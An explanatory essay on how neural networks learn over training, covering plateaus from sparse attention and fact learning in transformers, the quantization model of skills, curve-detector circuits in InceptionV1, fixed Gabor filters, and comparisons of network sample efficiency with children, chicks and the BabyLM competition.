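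Transformers contain attention layers, which let the model use earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues described a circuit of these layers called an induction head, which continues repeated text. If an unfamiliar surname has appeared once as the tokens "Kow" and "alski", the circuit predicts "alski" the next time "Kow" appears. One attention layer labels each token with information about the one before it, and a later layer uses those labels to find the token that followed "Kow" and copies it. The circuit formed at the same time as models suddenly got better at learning from examples in a prompt.

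Both layers need sparse attention, which concentrates on one or a few tokens. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) investigated why it appears abruptly. In their simplest task, the model receives T tokens, each a list of d numbers, and must compute an output from the last token alone. Attention starts out evenly spread, so with 512 tokens the last one gets a weight of only 1/512. With so little weight on that token, the model is slow to learn how to use it, and until it can use the token, training barely increases the attention to it. Slight progress in either speeds up the other, until both improve rapidly. The growth resembles the S-shaped curves of deep linear networks.

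The plateau in this model lasts for a time roughly proportional to:

T × √d / B

Here B is the number of times the relevant token appears in the input. Doubling the length of the input doubles the wait, and showing the relevant token twice halves it. In a two-layer transformer trained with Adam, the wait grew more slowly with length, as T^0.8, and depended more on d. Plain gradient descent was much slower than Adam.

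The group then trained transformers on a task that requires an induction head. The input was a list of token pairs followed by one token from the list, and the model had to output the other token in its pair. Doubling the number of pairs made the plateau about 4.8 times as long, while doubling the vocabulary made it 1.7 times as long. The steep dependence on the number of pairs may arise because two attention layers have to develop sparse patterns together.

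Repetition in the training data shortened these plateaus even when the test data contained no repetition. Repeating the relevant token within an input made the skill appear up to four times as fast. Using a few tokens more often across the whole dataset made it appear up to twice as fast. Too much repetition encouraged shortcuts that fail on ordinary inputs, such as choosing the most common partner in the list.

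### Learning facts

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied a plateau in a task closer to what language models do in practice. They invented people with six attributes each, such as a birthplace and an employer, and wrote many short biographies of them from templates. They trained a transformer with 44 million weights, not counting its token layers, on these texts. They then tested it on wordings it had not seen for that person, so it couldn't succeed by memorising sentences.

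The model first learned which attributes were common overall, such as which cities appeared often as birthplaces. Its performance then plateaued at the level of a model with no information about specific individuals. It began to connect names with facts only after this plateau, whose length was nearly proportional to the number of people. The three phases appeared across a range of learning rates, batch sizes and model sizes, though the plateau didn't necessarily last equally long in each case.

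Most of the delay came from forming the attention circuit that links an attribute to a name. A shortage of examples could also have explained it, since adding people leaves fewer biographies of each person per step. To test this, the group saved the attention patterns of a trained model and imposed them on a new model trained from scratch. With patterns saved after the plateau, the new model had no plateau on the same kind of data. Patterns saved very early, after 500 or 1,000 steps, were worse than untrained ones, because the first model had begun by attending to the type of attribute instead of the name.

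The model also formed the circuit sooner when some people appeared far more often in the data than others, and it could then use the circuit for everyone. But it learned about the rarest people more slowly afterwards. Shorter training runs and larger populations favoured a less balanced mix. The model stored more knowledge when the mix changed during training than with any fixed mix, because unbalanced data could shorten the plateau and more even data could then help it learn about the remaining people.

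### How sudden gains add up to a smooth curve

If skills appear suddenly, it may seem odd that the total loss falls so smoothly. In 2023 Michaud and colleagues proposed an explanation called the quantization model, in which a network's abilities consist of separate units that it has either learned or not. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple version:

loss ≈ sum of the frequencies of all skills not yet learned

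Suppose the frequency of the nth most common skill is proportional to n^−1.5 and the network learns the most common skills first. After it has learned n of them, the remaining loss is proportional to n^−0.5, so halving the loss requires four times as many skills. By the thousandth skill, each new one removes about 0.05% of the remaining loss. Thousands of these small drops together look like a smooth power law. *Position* (2025) describes how Michaud's group demonstrated this effect with a collection of parity tasks whose frequencies followed a power law.

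To predict the number of steps, the model assumes that the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency. In the example, learning four times as many skills would then take eight times as many steps, while the domino model predicts four times as many. Liu's group tested both predictions on 500 parity tasks and found that, with the best settings for Adam, the loss fell at a rate between the two. The original assumption therefore seems to overestimate how long rare skills take to learn when training uses Adam. The assumption also implies that loss should fall faster with more weights than with more training, but the refitted version of Hoffmann's formula has similar exponents for both (about 0.34 and 0.37).

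*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) raises a more basic objection to the quantization model, which usually treats skills as independent. This conflicts with the evidence that networks build some skills from others. Researchers can also identify the quantization model's units only after training, and these often don't match any skill a person would recognise.

Later work supports part of the model. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites an experiment that measured a language model's loss separately on different groups of examples and found sudden improvements that the average had hidden. But it points out that a jump on one task could come from several partial changes instead of a single new unit. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) found that useful internal features built up gradually before a network suddenly mastered a whole task.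 The idea of all-or-nothing skills may therefore describe a network's answers better than it describes the changes inside the network.

### Choosing a remedy

A loss curve can stay flat because the relevant examples are rare, because the network has not yet learned a prerequisite, or because the gradient is weak. The curve looks much the same in all three cases, but they need different remedies.

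If examples are rare, the network needs to see more of them. A pattern that occurs once in a billion tokens would turn up about once every ten steps with the batch size used for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A batch ten times as large would include it in most steps, but the model would still process a billion tokens per occurrence. Only changing the data, by collecting more relevant text or sampling it more often, improves learning speed per example here. The scaling law in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) assumes that repeating the whole dataset can't supply rare skills that the text doesn't contain.

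When a model lacks a prerequisite, the remedy is simpler material that leads to the target, or data that makes the necessary circuit form early, as the unbalanced biographies did. A very large batch can sometimes replace the prerequisite, but the model then needs far more examples. By the estimates above, it takes about 10,000 times as many to learn a four-input product directly as to learn it with a two-input intermediate step.

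A weak gradient can cause a plateau even when every example is relevant, as in sparse parity. Larger batches average out more of the gradient noise, so the plateau takes fewer steps. Optimizers that scale up small but consistent gradients can also help, as can shorter inputs when attention is spread over too many positions. A higher learning rate speeds up the hidden progress during the plateau, but only up to the stability limit. That limit depends on everything the network is learning, so the rate can't be raised for one slow skill alone unless that skill has its own weights.

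## What visual circuits show about learning speed

Sparse parity is an artificial puzzle, so it may exaggerate how badly gradient descent searches. Image networks offer a more natural test because researchers know what many of their early layers compute. Some of these computations can be described with a few numbers, but networks store them as thousands of separate weights. This could mean that networks learn wastefully, depending on when the features form during training and whether supplying them in advance saves time. The evidence here concerns learning speed per step and per example.

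### From edges to object parts

A convolutional network processes an image with filters, which are small grids of weights. A layer slides each filter across the image, multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them at every position, and adds up the products. Suppose the left column of a 3-by-3 filter contains −1s, the middle column 0s and the right column 1s. The sum is large wherever a dark area on the left meets a bright area on the right, so the filter detects vertical edges. The next layer applies its own filters to these sums, so it can combine edges into more complex shapes.

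Before training, the filters are random mixtures of many patterns. Theodosis's lecture notes, *What do deep networks learn and when do they learn it*, offer an intuition for why the filters specialise. A mixture of two edge detectors with different orientations barely detects edges, so a filter is more useful if it settles on one orientation.

The most closely studied example is InceptionV1, a network that Google researchers introduced in 2014 to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Its first five layers contain 1,056 neurons. According to a description quoted in Dynamically Typed, a machine learning newsletter, these layers progress from raw pixels to boundaries, then to basic shapes such as curves and circles, and eventually to eyes and very small heads. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traces how neurons build on earlier ones. Circle detectors combine curves, and detectors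 for dog heads and cars combine the parts of those objects.

These detectors affect how the network classifies images. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) reports that removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals that faced right. He estimates that researchers understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of the early layers.

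### How researchers identified the curve detectors

In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata and colleagues examined ten neurons in layer 3b. Each responds most strongly to curves of one orientation, and together they cover most orientations.

A neuron that responds to curves might be detecting something that often appears alongside them. For example, many of the photographs that most strongly activated neuron 379 showed clocks. To rule out other explanations, the group used gradient descent to adjust an image's pixels, instead of the network's weights, to maximize the neuron's response. The result was always a curve, even when they pushed the method to produce varied images. They also calculated how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed to the response to a photograph, and found that the contributions came from the curves in it.

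Cammarata then sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing how neuron 379 had responded. His labels agreed well with the neuron's strong responses, but its output is above zero only about 11% of the time, and usually only slightly. Weighted by the size of the response, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its output. The group suspects labelling errors and noisy images explain the rest. They found subtle curves in many of the pictures Cammarata had not labelled as curves, but weak responses remain harder to interpret than strong ones.

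Drawn curves gave the clearest results. A drawing of a curve with the right orientation and radius could produce a response 24 standard deviations above the average. As a curve rotated, one neuron's response faded and another's grew. The neurons responded less to sharp angles than to smooth arcs, which suggests that they detect curvature and not just lines in the right place. The neurons aren't fully reliable, though, because barely visible changes to a drawing could shift their response by several standard deviations.

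Earlier layers contain rougher versions of the same detectors. In each of the two layers before 3b, neurons that respond to a curve also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, but the neurons in 3b do not.

### One pattern, many copies

Because a convolutional layer uses the same filter at every position, it has to learn to detect a particular curve only once for the whole image. It does not share weights across rotations, so training must find separate weights for each of the ten curve detectors.

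It finds nearly the same set ten times. Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020), in *Thread*, the introduction to a series of articles on InceptionV1, describe how networks learn transformed copies of a feature and connect them with symmetric weights. In the curve circuit, each detector in 3b receives positive weights from earlier detectors with a similar orientation and negative weights from those with an opposing one. Rotating the whole arrangement gives approximately the weights for another detector. If the earlier neuron has orientation a and the later one has orientation b, then:

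weights from a to b ≈ a pattern that depends only on b − a, rotated by a

Ten earlier neurons and ten later ones make 100 pairs, each with its own small grid of weights. If the orientations were evenly spaced and the symmetry were exact, only ten of these grids would be distinct, and the other 90 would be rotated copies of those ten.

Edge filters follow an even shorter rule. Many resemble Gabor functions, which are patterns of parallel stripes that fade with distance from the centre. Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2019), in *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness*, use this version, to which they add a scale factor:

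weight at (x, y) = scale × exp(−σ²(x′² + γ²y′²)) × cos(λx′ + ψ)

Here x′ and y′ are the coordinates rotated by some angle. The other numbers set how quickly the stripes fade (σ), how elongated the pattern is (γ), how closely the stripes are spaced (λ) and where they start (ψ). Six numbers determine a filter of any size. If the angles are fixed in advance, a family of eight filters that differ only in orientation and scale needs 12 numbers, while eight separate 7-by-7 filters have 392 weights.

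Learned filters fit such formulas well but not perfectly. In *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021) placed a single 11-by-11 filter at the start of a network that classified greyscale photographs. After training, its 121 weights formed a spot surrounded by a ring of the opposite sign. A formula whose shape depends on just one number had a correlation of 93.67% with these weights, so it accounts for about 88% of their variation. The remaining 12% could be noise or something useful that the formula leaves out.

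### A circuit written by hand

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, worked out from the trained weights how InceptionV1 builds curves from lines and edges. They then used the same ideas to write a replacement circuit by hand, without any training. Olah describes it as a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. On drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations, the hand-written neurons responded approximately as the trained ones did.

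The researchers had therefore understood the main rules behind the circuit. But photographs are a harder test than drawings, and similar responses to drawings don't guarantee that the full network would classify images equally well with the replacement installed.

The network also has ways of representing curves besides the ten neurons, whose orientations leave gaps, two of them large. Gorton's *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) looked for the missing orientations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. One feature can involve several neurons, each of which also contributes to other features, so researchers who examine neurons one at a time may miss it. Some of the features the autoencoder found respond to curves whose orientations fall in the gaps.

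If a neuron contributes to several features, weights that look like a wasteful copy of the curve rule may also help compute other features, so the circuit may be less redundant than it seems.

### Why redundancy doesn't mean slow learning

A person could describe the curve circuit with one pattern and a list of angles, but gradient descent set each weight separately, using more than a million labelled photographs. This suggests that a learner able to find the rule directly would need far less training.

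The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to the number of training steps it needs, because every step updates all the weights. Ten separate copies of a detector can learn at the same time, so they take more memory but don't have to lengthen the serial training time.

Learning a separate curve detector for each orientation can require more examples than learning a shared one. Each detector learns mainly from curves near its own orientation, so each of ten detectors gets perhaps a tenth of the useful examples that a shared one would. This is unlikely to matter much for curves. InceptionV1 computes the output of each neuron in layer 3b at 784 positions (28 × 28) in an image. If a detector responds at 11% of them, a batch of 100 images produces about 8,600 responses. Most are weak, but every batch still contains information about every orientation. Having fewer examples per detector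 would matter much more for a feature that appeared in only one image in a million.

The hand-written circuit also doesn't show that a faster way of learning exists. Its designers had a trained network to study, so gradient descent had already done the search. A fair comparison would need a method that starts from photographs, without any knowledge of the finished circuit, and reaches similar detectors in fewer steps. Linear algebra is such a method for sparse parity, because it starts from the same examples as the network.

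A more basic problem with judging speed from a finished circuit is that the final weights might look identical whether the curve detectors formed in the first thousand steps or halfway through training. They might have formed late because curves are hard to learn, because the edge detectors weren't ready, or because other features were reducing the loss faster. Olah's presentation listed how circuits evolve during training as an open question.

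### When visual features form

In *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks*, Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2018) tracked edge filters through training. In one experiment, they trained 100 small networks on greyscale versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs. They treated each 3-by-3 filter as a point in nine-dimensional space, with one dimension for each weight. The first layers of the 100 networks supplied 6,400 points.

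Edge filters of every orientation form a circle in this space, because rotating an edge through 360 degrees returns it to where it started. The researchers used topological methods, which find loops and clusters in clouds of points, to see when the circle appeared. They repeated the experiment with 60 networks trained on colour images.

| Images | Circle appears in first layer | Circle appears in second layer | Full training run |
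|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 400 batches (0.6% of the run) | 2,000 batches (2.9%) | 70,000 batches |
| Colour | 300 batches (0.3%) | 1,000 batches (1%) | 100,000 batches |

At 124 images per batch, 400 batches are about one pass through the 50,000 training images. Edge detectors therefore formed very early, but the first layer hadn't finished learning when they appeared. Its circle had broken apart by 500 batches in both experiments. In the colour networks, the circle returned at 1,500 batches with extra structure inside it. The fully trained greyscale networks had separate clusters in the first layer instead of a clear circle.

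The study also provides little evidence about curves, which are difficult to represent in a 3-by-3 filter. To find out when the curve detectors in InceptionV1 formed, researchers would need copies of the network saved throughout its training, and would have to run the same tests with drawn curves on each copy.

In 2017 Raghu, Gilmer, Yosinski and Sohl-Dickstein compared each layer of a network during training with its own final state. As Theodosis describes, the layers nearest the input generally reached their final state first, but the two layers nearest the output also settled early. This order is consistent with later layers having to wait for earlier ones, but later layers might instead take longer because their features are harder to learn.

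A 2019 experiment by Achille, Rovere and Soatto gives better evidence that later learning depends on early features. They trained networks on blurred images and then switched to sharp ones. Networks that switched early recovered fully, but those that switched late remained less accurate even after much more training. Starting with upside-down images, which leaves edges intact, caused no lasting damage. They called the period when blur does lasting damage a critical period, by analogy with animals whose sight never fully develops if something obstructs it early in life.

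One explanation is that blur removes fine edges, so the network builds its later layers on coarse features and then has trouble rebuilding those layers. If so, early training matters more than its length suggests, and extra steps later can't always make up for a bad start. But the experiment doesn't show that learning edges from sharp images takes a long time.

### Supplying the features in advance

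If a network spends much of its training waiting for edge filters, giving it those filters from the start should help, much as newborn animals start life with some working vision. In *Gabor Filter Assisted Energy Efficient Fast Learning Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sarwar, Panda and Roy (2017) tried this with Gabor filters that stayed fixed throughout training. On MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits, their small network gave these results:

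| Filters held fixed | Accuracy lost | Energy saved in training | Training time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.62% | 20.7% | 9.5% |
| First layer and half of the second | 1.14% | 34.5% | 22.3% |
| Both layers | 5.85% | 48.3% | 53% |

The ordinary network was 99.09% accurate, so even the smallest drop in accuracy raised the error rate from 0.9% to about 1.5%. With both layers fixed, the error rate rose to nearly 7%.

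These savings came from reducing the computation in each step, not from increasing how much the network learned per step. Every network made 100 passes through the data, but the fixed filters saved time because the computer didn't have to calculate their gradients or update them. The energy figures are estimates based on a count of the operations involved.

Sarwar and colleagues also tested a larger network on CIFAR-10, where the ordinary version reached 88.5% accuracy. Fixing two thirds of the filters in each convolutional layer saved about 29% of the energy but lowered accuracy by 3.3%. They then used some of the Gabor filters only as a starting point. The filters in the first of the network's three blocks stayed fixed, while those in the other two could change for the first 30% of training. This reduced the accuracy loss to just under 2% and still saved 24% of the energy.

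Fixing only the first layer seems to do less harm. Pérez and colleagues cite a result that AlexNet, an image network from 2012, kept its usual accuracy on ImageNet with Gabor filters in its first layer. A formula for edges may be good enough for the first layer of many networks, while later layers need patterns that the formula can't produce.

In 2020, Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi reached a similar conclusion by training networks without labels on heavily altered versions of a single photograph. The first few layers were as good as those trained on millions of labelled images. Deeper layers were worse than those trained with labels, even when the unlabelled training used millions of images. This is strong evidence that early layers don't need much variety in their data. It is weaker evidence about how many training steps they need, because the networks still trained on a very large number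 of altered images.

Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson found that supplying edge features reduced the number of training steps. They added the outputs of 64 fixed edge filters to the input at each pixel and let the network's own layers learn as usual. Training was twice as fast on MNIST and 3.5 times as fast on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Edge filters also helped more than random ones, so the benefit didn't come only from having more inputs.

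In another test, they replaced the first layer of a network with ideal edge filters, trained the network on MNIST's handwritten digits and tested it on SVHN's photographed house numbers. Its accuracy was poor, at 28%, but better than the 11% for an ordinary network, the 12% for one with random fixed filters and the roughly 10% expected from guessing. The edge filters apparently helped the network learn something less specific to handwriting.

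The faster training required more computation. With 64 extra values per pixel, the first layer has 65 inputs per pixel instead of one. In the network used for the other digit experiments, which took 28-by-28 images, this would raise the number of multiplications per image about eightfold. Even if that network needed 3.5 times fewer steps, it would use more than twice as much arithmetic overall, so it would learn faster per step and per example but slower per FLOP.

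### How much time early features can save

The reduction in steps is surprisingly large, given how early edge filters form. Suppose a network trains for 100,000 steps and finishes its edge filters after 2,000. By then, its later layers have also had some training. A network that starts with the same filters has untrained later layers, so it is at most about 2,000 steps ahead and should still need at least 98,000 steps.

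The saving reaches 2% only if the later layers could learn nothing useful until the edges were ready. If they were already making progress, it is smaller. But a speed-up of 3.5 times would shorten the run to about 28,600 steps, so some part of this reasoning must fail in the SVHN experiment. There are at least three possible reasons:

- The network may not really have finished its edge filters when they first appeared. Later layers could have been waiting for improvements long afterwards, which would fit the way the circle broke apart and re-formed.
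- Later layers may have adapted to poor features at the start and needed time to undo this, as in the experiments with blurred images.
- The supplied filters may have been better than the ones the network would have learned. They also came in addition to its own first layer, so the network effectively had an extra layer of processing.

Only the first two would mean that slow learning of edges had held back the rest of the network. Researchers could test them by copying edge filters from an ordinary run into new networks, some taken at 2% of training and others at the end. If both kinds shortened training by the same number of steps, the early filters were already good enough. If the final ones saved many more steps, the unrefined filters had been slowing the later layers. Zucchet's group ran the same kind of test with attention patterns in language models.

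### From image networks to language models

The evidence from visual circuits is mainly relevant to the premise that each training step can change a network only so much. In small image networks, a few hundred steps were enough to turn random filters into edge detectors, so the most basic features don't look like a serious obstacle. More complex features could take much longer, because they depend on earlier ones and may have to compete with more common features for the same weights, as in the domino effect.

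None of this shows whether larger networks need more training steps. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson timed edge filters only in networks with two convolutional layers. Raghu's group measured the order in which layers settle, which doesn't show how many steps they need.

Language models also differ from image networks in what they have to learn. Researchers knew what a good edge filter looked like before they trained image networks, and they could make more by rotating it. No similar rule would generate the birthplaces of thousands of people or the meanings of rare words. Edges also appear in almost every photograph, and an image network usually trains on the same photographs many times, whereas many facts in a language model's training data appear rarely.

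The closest equivalent of an edge filter in a language model may be a general-purpose circuit such as an induction head. If a model forms such circuits in the first few percent of training and learns rarer skills and facts after that, supplying the circuits in advance would save only a few percent of the steps. The saving could be larger if the circuits keep improving for much longer, or if early mistakes in them slow down later learning. One test would be to give a large model working induction heads at the start and count how many fewer steps it needs to reach the same loss.

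## Learning from few examples: networks, children and animals

A child has heard fewer than 100 million words by about age 13, according to the organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on similar amounts of text. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash trained on 45 trillion tokens, or roughly 34 trillion words, which is about 340,000 times as many. The model also knows far more facts than any teenager, but some people still take the gap in training data as a sign that networks learn too slowly to become generally intelligent.

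The gap is in how fast networks learn per example, and it affects serial training time only indirectly. If developers run short of new text, they will need to get more out of each example, and some ways of doing that take many more steps.

### The case against scaling slow learners

In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard (2025) argues that general intelligence requires quick and efficient learning, and that a large collection of slowly learned skills cannot replace it. His main example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. It first imitated human games and then played against itself for what Bouchard counts as 60,000 years. He assumes, very generously, that a professional player has spent two thirds of 35 years on the game, or about 23 years. By that count, people still learn the game more than 2,500 times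 as fast as AlphaStar.

Bouchard thinks more data can't close this gap, partly because the data often doesn't exist. For example, few recordings of psychotherapy sessions or private business negotiations are available. Many kinds of work also keep changing, so workers have to adapt to new situations before anyone has collected thousands of examples of them. Bouchard puts the chance of artificial general intelligence before the end of 2032 at well below 1 in 1,000.

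The argument is strongest if a system must learn every new skill from scratch. AlphaStar started with no experience outside the game, whereas a human player already understands maps, objects and opponents. AlphaStar also learned largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards success and can provide little information per game. A network that already has broad skills might need far fewer examples to learn a new one.

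### What evolution supplied

People don't start from nothing either. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* attributes much of the human advantage to inductive bias, the built-in structure that makes a learner better suited to some patterns than others. Evolution has adjusted this structure over many generations, because each animal has only one short life to learn in. A network can start with a worse inductive bias because developers can train it once and then copy it. On this view, a fair count of the data behind human intelligence would include some of the data that shaped our ancestors.

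Dubey and colleagues showed in 2018 how much people rely on prior knowledge. They redrew a simple video game so that its objects no longer looked like familiar things, but kept its rules the same. Players took over 20 minutes to finish the redrawn game, compared with about 2 minutes for the original. But adults acquire much of this knowledge after birth, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of it comes from evolution.

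The human genome is too small to specify each connection in the brain. It has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes, while rough estimates put the number of connections at 100 trillion. Genes must therefore provide rules for growth and learning.

They may also provide training data. Before an animal's eyes first open, waves of spontaneous activity cross its retinas. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) describes transformers trained on simulated retinal waves. Their early layers became sensitive to edges and their later layers to shapes, and units in later layers responded to larger areas of the image. Newborn visual systems have all three properties, and the untrained transformers had none. Some structure that looks inborn may therefore come from learning before birth, though we can't tell from this how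 many later examples it saves.

*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* raises a difficulty for explanations based on inborn knowledge. Some prey animals can run within hours of birth, but a human infant takes more than 5,000 hours to start crawling. If detailed inborn skills made people intelligent, we might expect infants to be capable sooner. Evolution could instead have given people a better way of learning, in which case we would still need to explain why networks need so much data.

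### How much a child takes in

Another reply is that children have plenty of data, most of it sensory. In 2024 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has received about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes. That was about 50 times as much data as the text used to train a large language model at the time.

The number of bytes may be a poor measure of how much there is to learn. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* points out that most sensory input is predictable from what came just before, and estimates that an image carries about as much information as a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. It also notes that deaf people and blind people often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. But both groups still have their other senses, so this shows that no single sense is essential,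 not that sensory data as a whole matters little.

Sensory experience could help explain how children learn what objects are and how they behave, but it less obviously explains how children learn grammar from a tiny fraction of the words used to train a language model.

### Learning within a prompt

Large language models can also learn from examples in a prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Suppose a prompt contains the pairs 3 → 10, 5 → 16 and 8 → 25, followed by 7 and an arrow. A capable model can work out that the rule is to triple the number and add one, and answer 22. It does this without computing a gradient or changing its weights. As the model reads, its attention layers compute a set of numbers for each token and keep them available while it processes later tokens, so it can use the examples immediately.

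Learning from examples in the prompt is faster than gradient descent, but depends on it. Gradient descent takes thousands of steps to build general circuits such as induction heads, which then let a network pick up patterns it wasn't trained on. An adult who learns a new card game in ten minutes relies on earlier learning in a similar way, so comparing those ten minutes with a network's entire training run compares fast learning with slow learning.

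Kalamang is a language with fewer than 200 speakers. In 2024 Google reported that its Gemini 1.5 model, given a grammar book and other materials in its prompt, translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Aycock and colleagues later found that most of the benefit came from the book's example sentences and little from its explanations of grammar, so although the model learned quickly, it may not have learned the way a linguist would.

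Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* questions the common claim that models learn efficiently within a prompt. It suggests that there must be many kinds of sample efficiency. Its human examples, which may have little in common, include learning to drive in a few dozen hours, settling into a new job and finding the trick that solves a hard mathematical problem. A model that can learn short patterns from a prompt may not be able to do all of these.

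Retention is a clearer limitation. A conversation doesn't change the model's weights, so the model starts the next one without anything it learned. Software can save notes and insert them into later prompts, but they use some of the prompt's limited space, and the model must process them again. The notes must also express in words what a person might learn as a habit or a sense of judgment.

Dynamic evaluation avoids this by continuing to update the weights on new material while the model is in use. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* reports that hardly anyone uses it. It would preserve what the model learns, but it relies on gradient steps, so it again matters how much the model can learn from each one. In-context learning is thus good evidence that networks can adapt from a few examples, but it does little to show that they can build up experience over months of work.

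### Chicks and simulated chicks

A language model differs from a child in almost every way. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) instead compared vision transformers with chicks that had seen the same surroundings. In earlier experiments, newly hatched chicks were raised in chambers where the only object was a virtual one on a screen, turning through a range of 60 degrees. After a week, the chicks saw this object from new angles on one screen and an unfamiliar object on another. A trial counted as correct if a chick spent more time with the familiar object. The chicks did well on all 11 new ranges of viewpoints.

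The researchers rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine and sent a virtual chick through it. The virtual chick walked to random places while facing the object, then turned its head at random for 9.5 seconds. In each of four versions of the chamber, it recorded 80,000 small images at 10 per second, which amounts to about 2.2 hours of experience.

They used these images to train vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and apply attention to them. Unlike convolutional networks, these transformers have no built-in assumption that nearby pixels belong together. They trained each network, without labels, to represent images from the same 300-millisecond window in similar ways.

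To test the networks, the researchers froze their weights and trained a simple classifier on their output to tell the two objects apart. The networks matched or beat the chicks when the classifier was trained on 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges, and performed about as well as the chicks when it was trained on only one. Larger networks didn't need more images. As the number of images rose from 1,250 to 80,000, networks with about 17, 36 and 59 million weights improved at nearly the same rate.

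The experiment equalises the visual surroundings and the objects in the test, but several differences remain:

- **Number of images.** Pandey's group assumes that a chick's brain learns from a new image every 100 milliseconds and that the chick sleeps half the time. This gives about 430,000 images on the first day and 3 million in a week. The networks had only 80,000 distinct images but went through them 100 times, for a total of 8 million.
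- **Labels.** The classifier trained on 11,000 labelled images, while the chicks had no labels at all. In a version without labels, a network chose correctly 62.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.
- **Control.** Real chicks chose where to look. The virtual chick followed a script that kept the object in the centre of its view as it walked, which may have made learning easier.
- **Starting point.** The chicks' visual systems had developed before hatching, but the networks began with random weights.

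The result is good evidence that a general-purpose network can learn to recognise an object from very limited surroundings, but weaker evidence that it learns as much per image as a chick does. Recognising one object is also only a small part of what an animal learns.

### A child's view of the world

Researchers have tried something similar with SAYCam, a collection of videos from cameras that three young children wore on their heads. In 2024 Vong, Wang, Orhan and Lake used 61 hours of video from one child, recorded when the child was 6 to 25 months old. They paired about 600,000 video frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances, most of them from the child's parents. They trained a network to give matching representations to words and images that occurred together.

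In the main test, the network received a word and had to choose the matching picture from four. It was right 61.6% of the time across 22 categories, where guessing would score 25%. OpenAI's CLIP, which trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored 66.7%. On pictures of isolated objects that didn't come from the child's surroundings, the child-trained network scored only 34.7%, so a lot of what it had learned was tied to that home.

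Orhan and Lake (2024) trained networks on about 200 hours of video from a single child, without language. On average, their best networks reached around 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet. They also learned broad categories of objects without labels. Networks trained to fill in hidden parts of a picture could extend an object's rough outline, colour and texture, but struggled with finer details.

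Both studies use what a child saw, including long stretches of floor and wall, but neither matches the child's total experience. The 61 hours of recordings in Vong's study cover about 1% of the child's waking hours over that period, which puts the network at a disadvantage. But the network also has help the child lacks, including written transcripts that mark where each word begins and ends, and many passes through the same recordings. Neither study tested the child on the same tasks. The two studies show that a general-purpose network can learn some word meanings and visual categories from a small sample of one child's life, but not how its learning speed compares with the child's.

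### BabyLM

BabyLM deals with language more directly. Since 2023 its organisers have invited teams to train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder track. The words come partly from speech to children, dialogue and children's books. Most of the tests cover grammar and basic language understanding.

In the first round, the winning model scored higher overall than models trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried curriculum learning, which presents easier material first, as parents and schools do, but it usually helped little or not at all. In the 2024 round, which had 31 entries, the best approach combined two training tasks: predicting the next word and filling in missing ones. No entry trained on both images and text beat the organisers' baseline models. This result does not support the idea that sensory data explains the gap, although captioned still images are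 a poor imitation of a child's experience.

The competition equalises the number of words but not the amount of processing. The organisers found that models in the 2024 round tended to score higher when they were trained with more compute, which teams could add by repeating the text. For the 2025 round they limited every model to ten passes through its data. BabyLM also tests only part of what language models do. A model can learn most of English grammar from 100 million words, but it can't learn facts that those words don't contain.

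### Getting more from the same text

Repeating text too many times causes overfitting, in which a network begins to memorise its training examples and gets worse at predicting new ones. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss could go with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computation. Most of their experiments used 200 million tokens of web text.

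With standard settings, both more passes and more weights eventually raised the loss on new text. A model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. The remedy was much stronger weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so makes memorising harder. The best value for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one. With the settings tuned for each size, larger models became consistently better:

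loss ≈ 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

Here N is the number of weights in billions. The formula gives 3.47 for a model with 1.4 billion weights, so an infinitely large model would improve on it by only about 0.04.

Ensembles did even better. An ensemble averages the predictions of several models trained separately from different random starting weights. Each model may learn different patterns from the same text, so combining the models captures more patterns.

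| Method | Lowest loss from 200 million tokens |
|---|---|
| Standard settings | 3.75 (measured) |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited weights | 3.43 (extrapolated) |
| Unlimited ensemble of models with 300 million weights | 3.27 (extrapolated) |
| Unlimited ensemble of unlimited models | 3.17 (extrapolated) |

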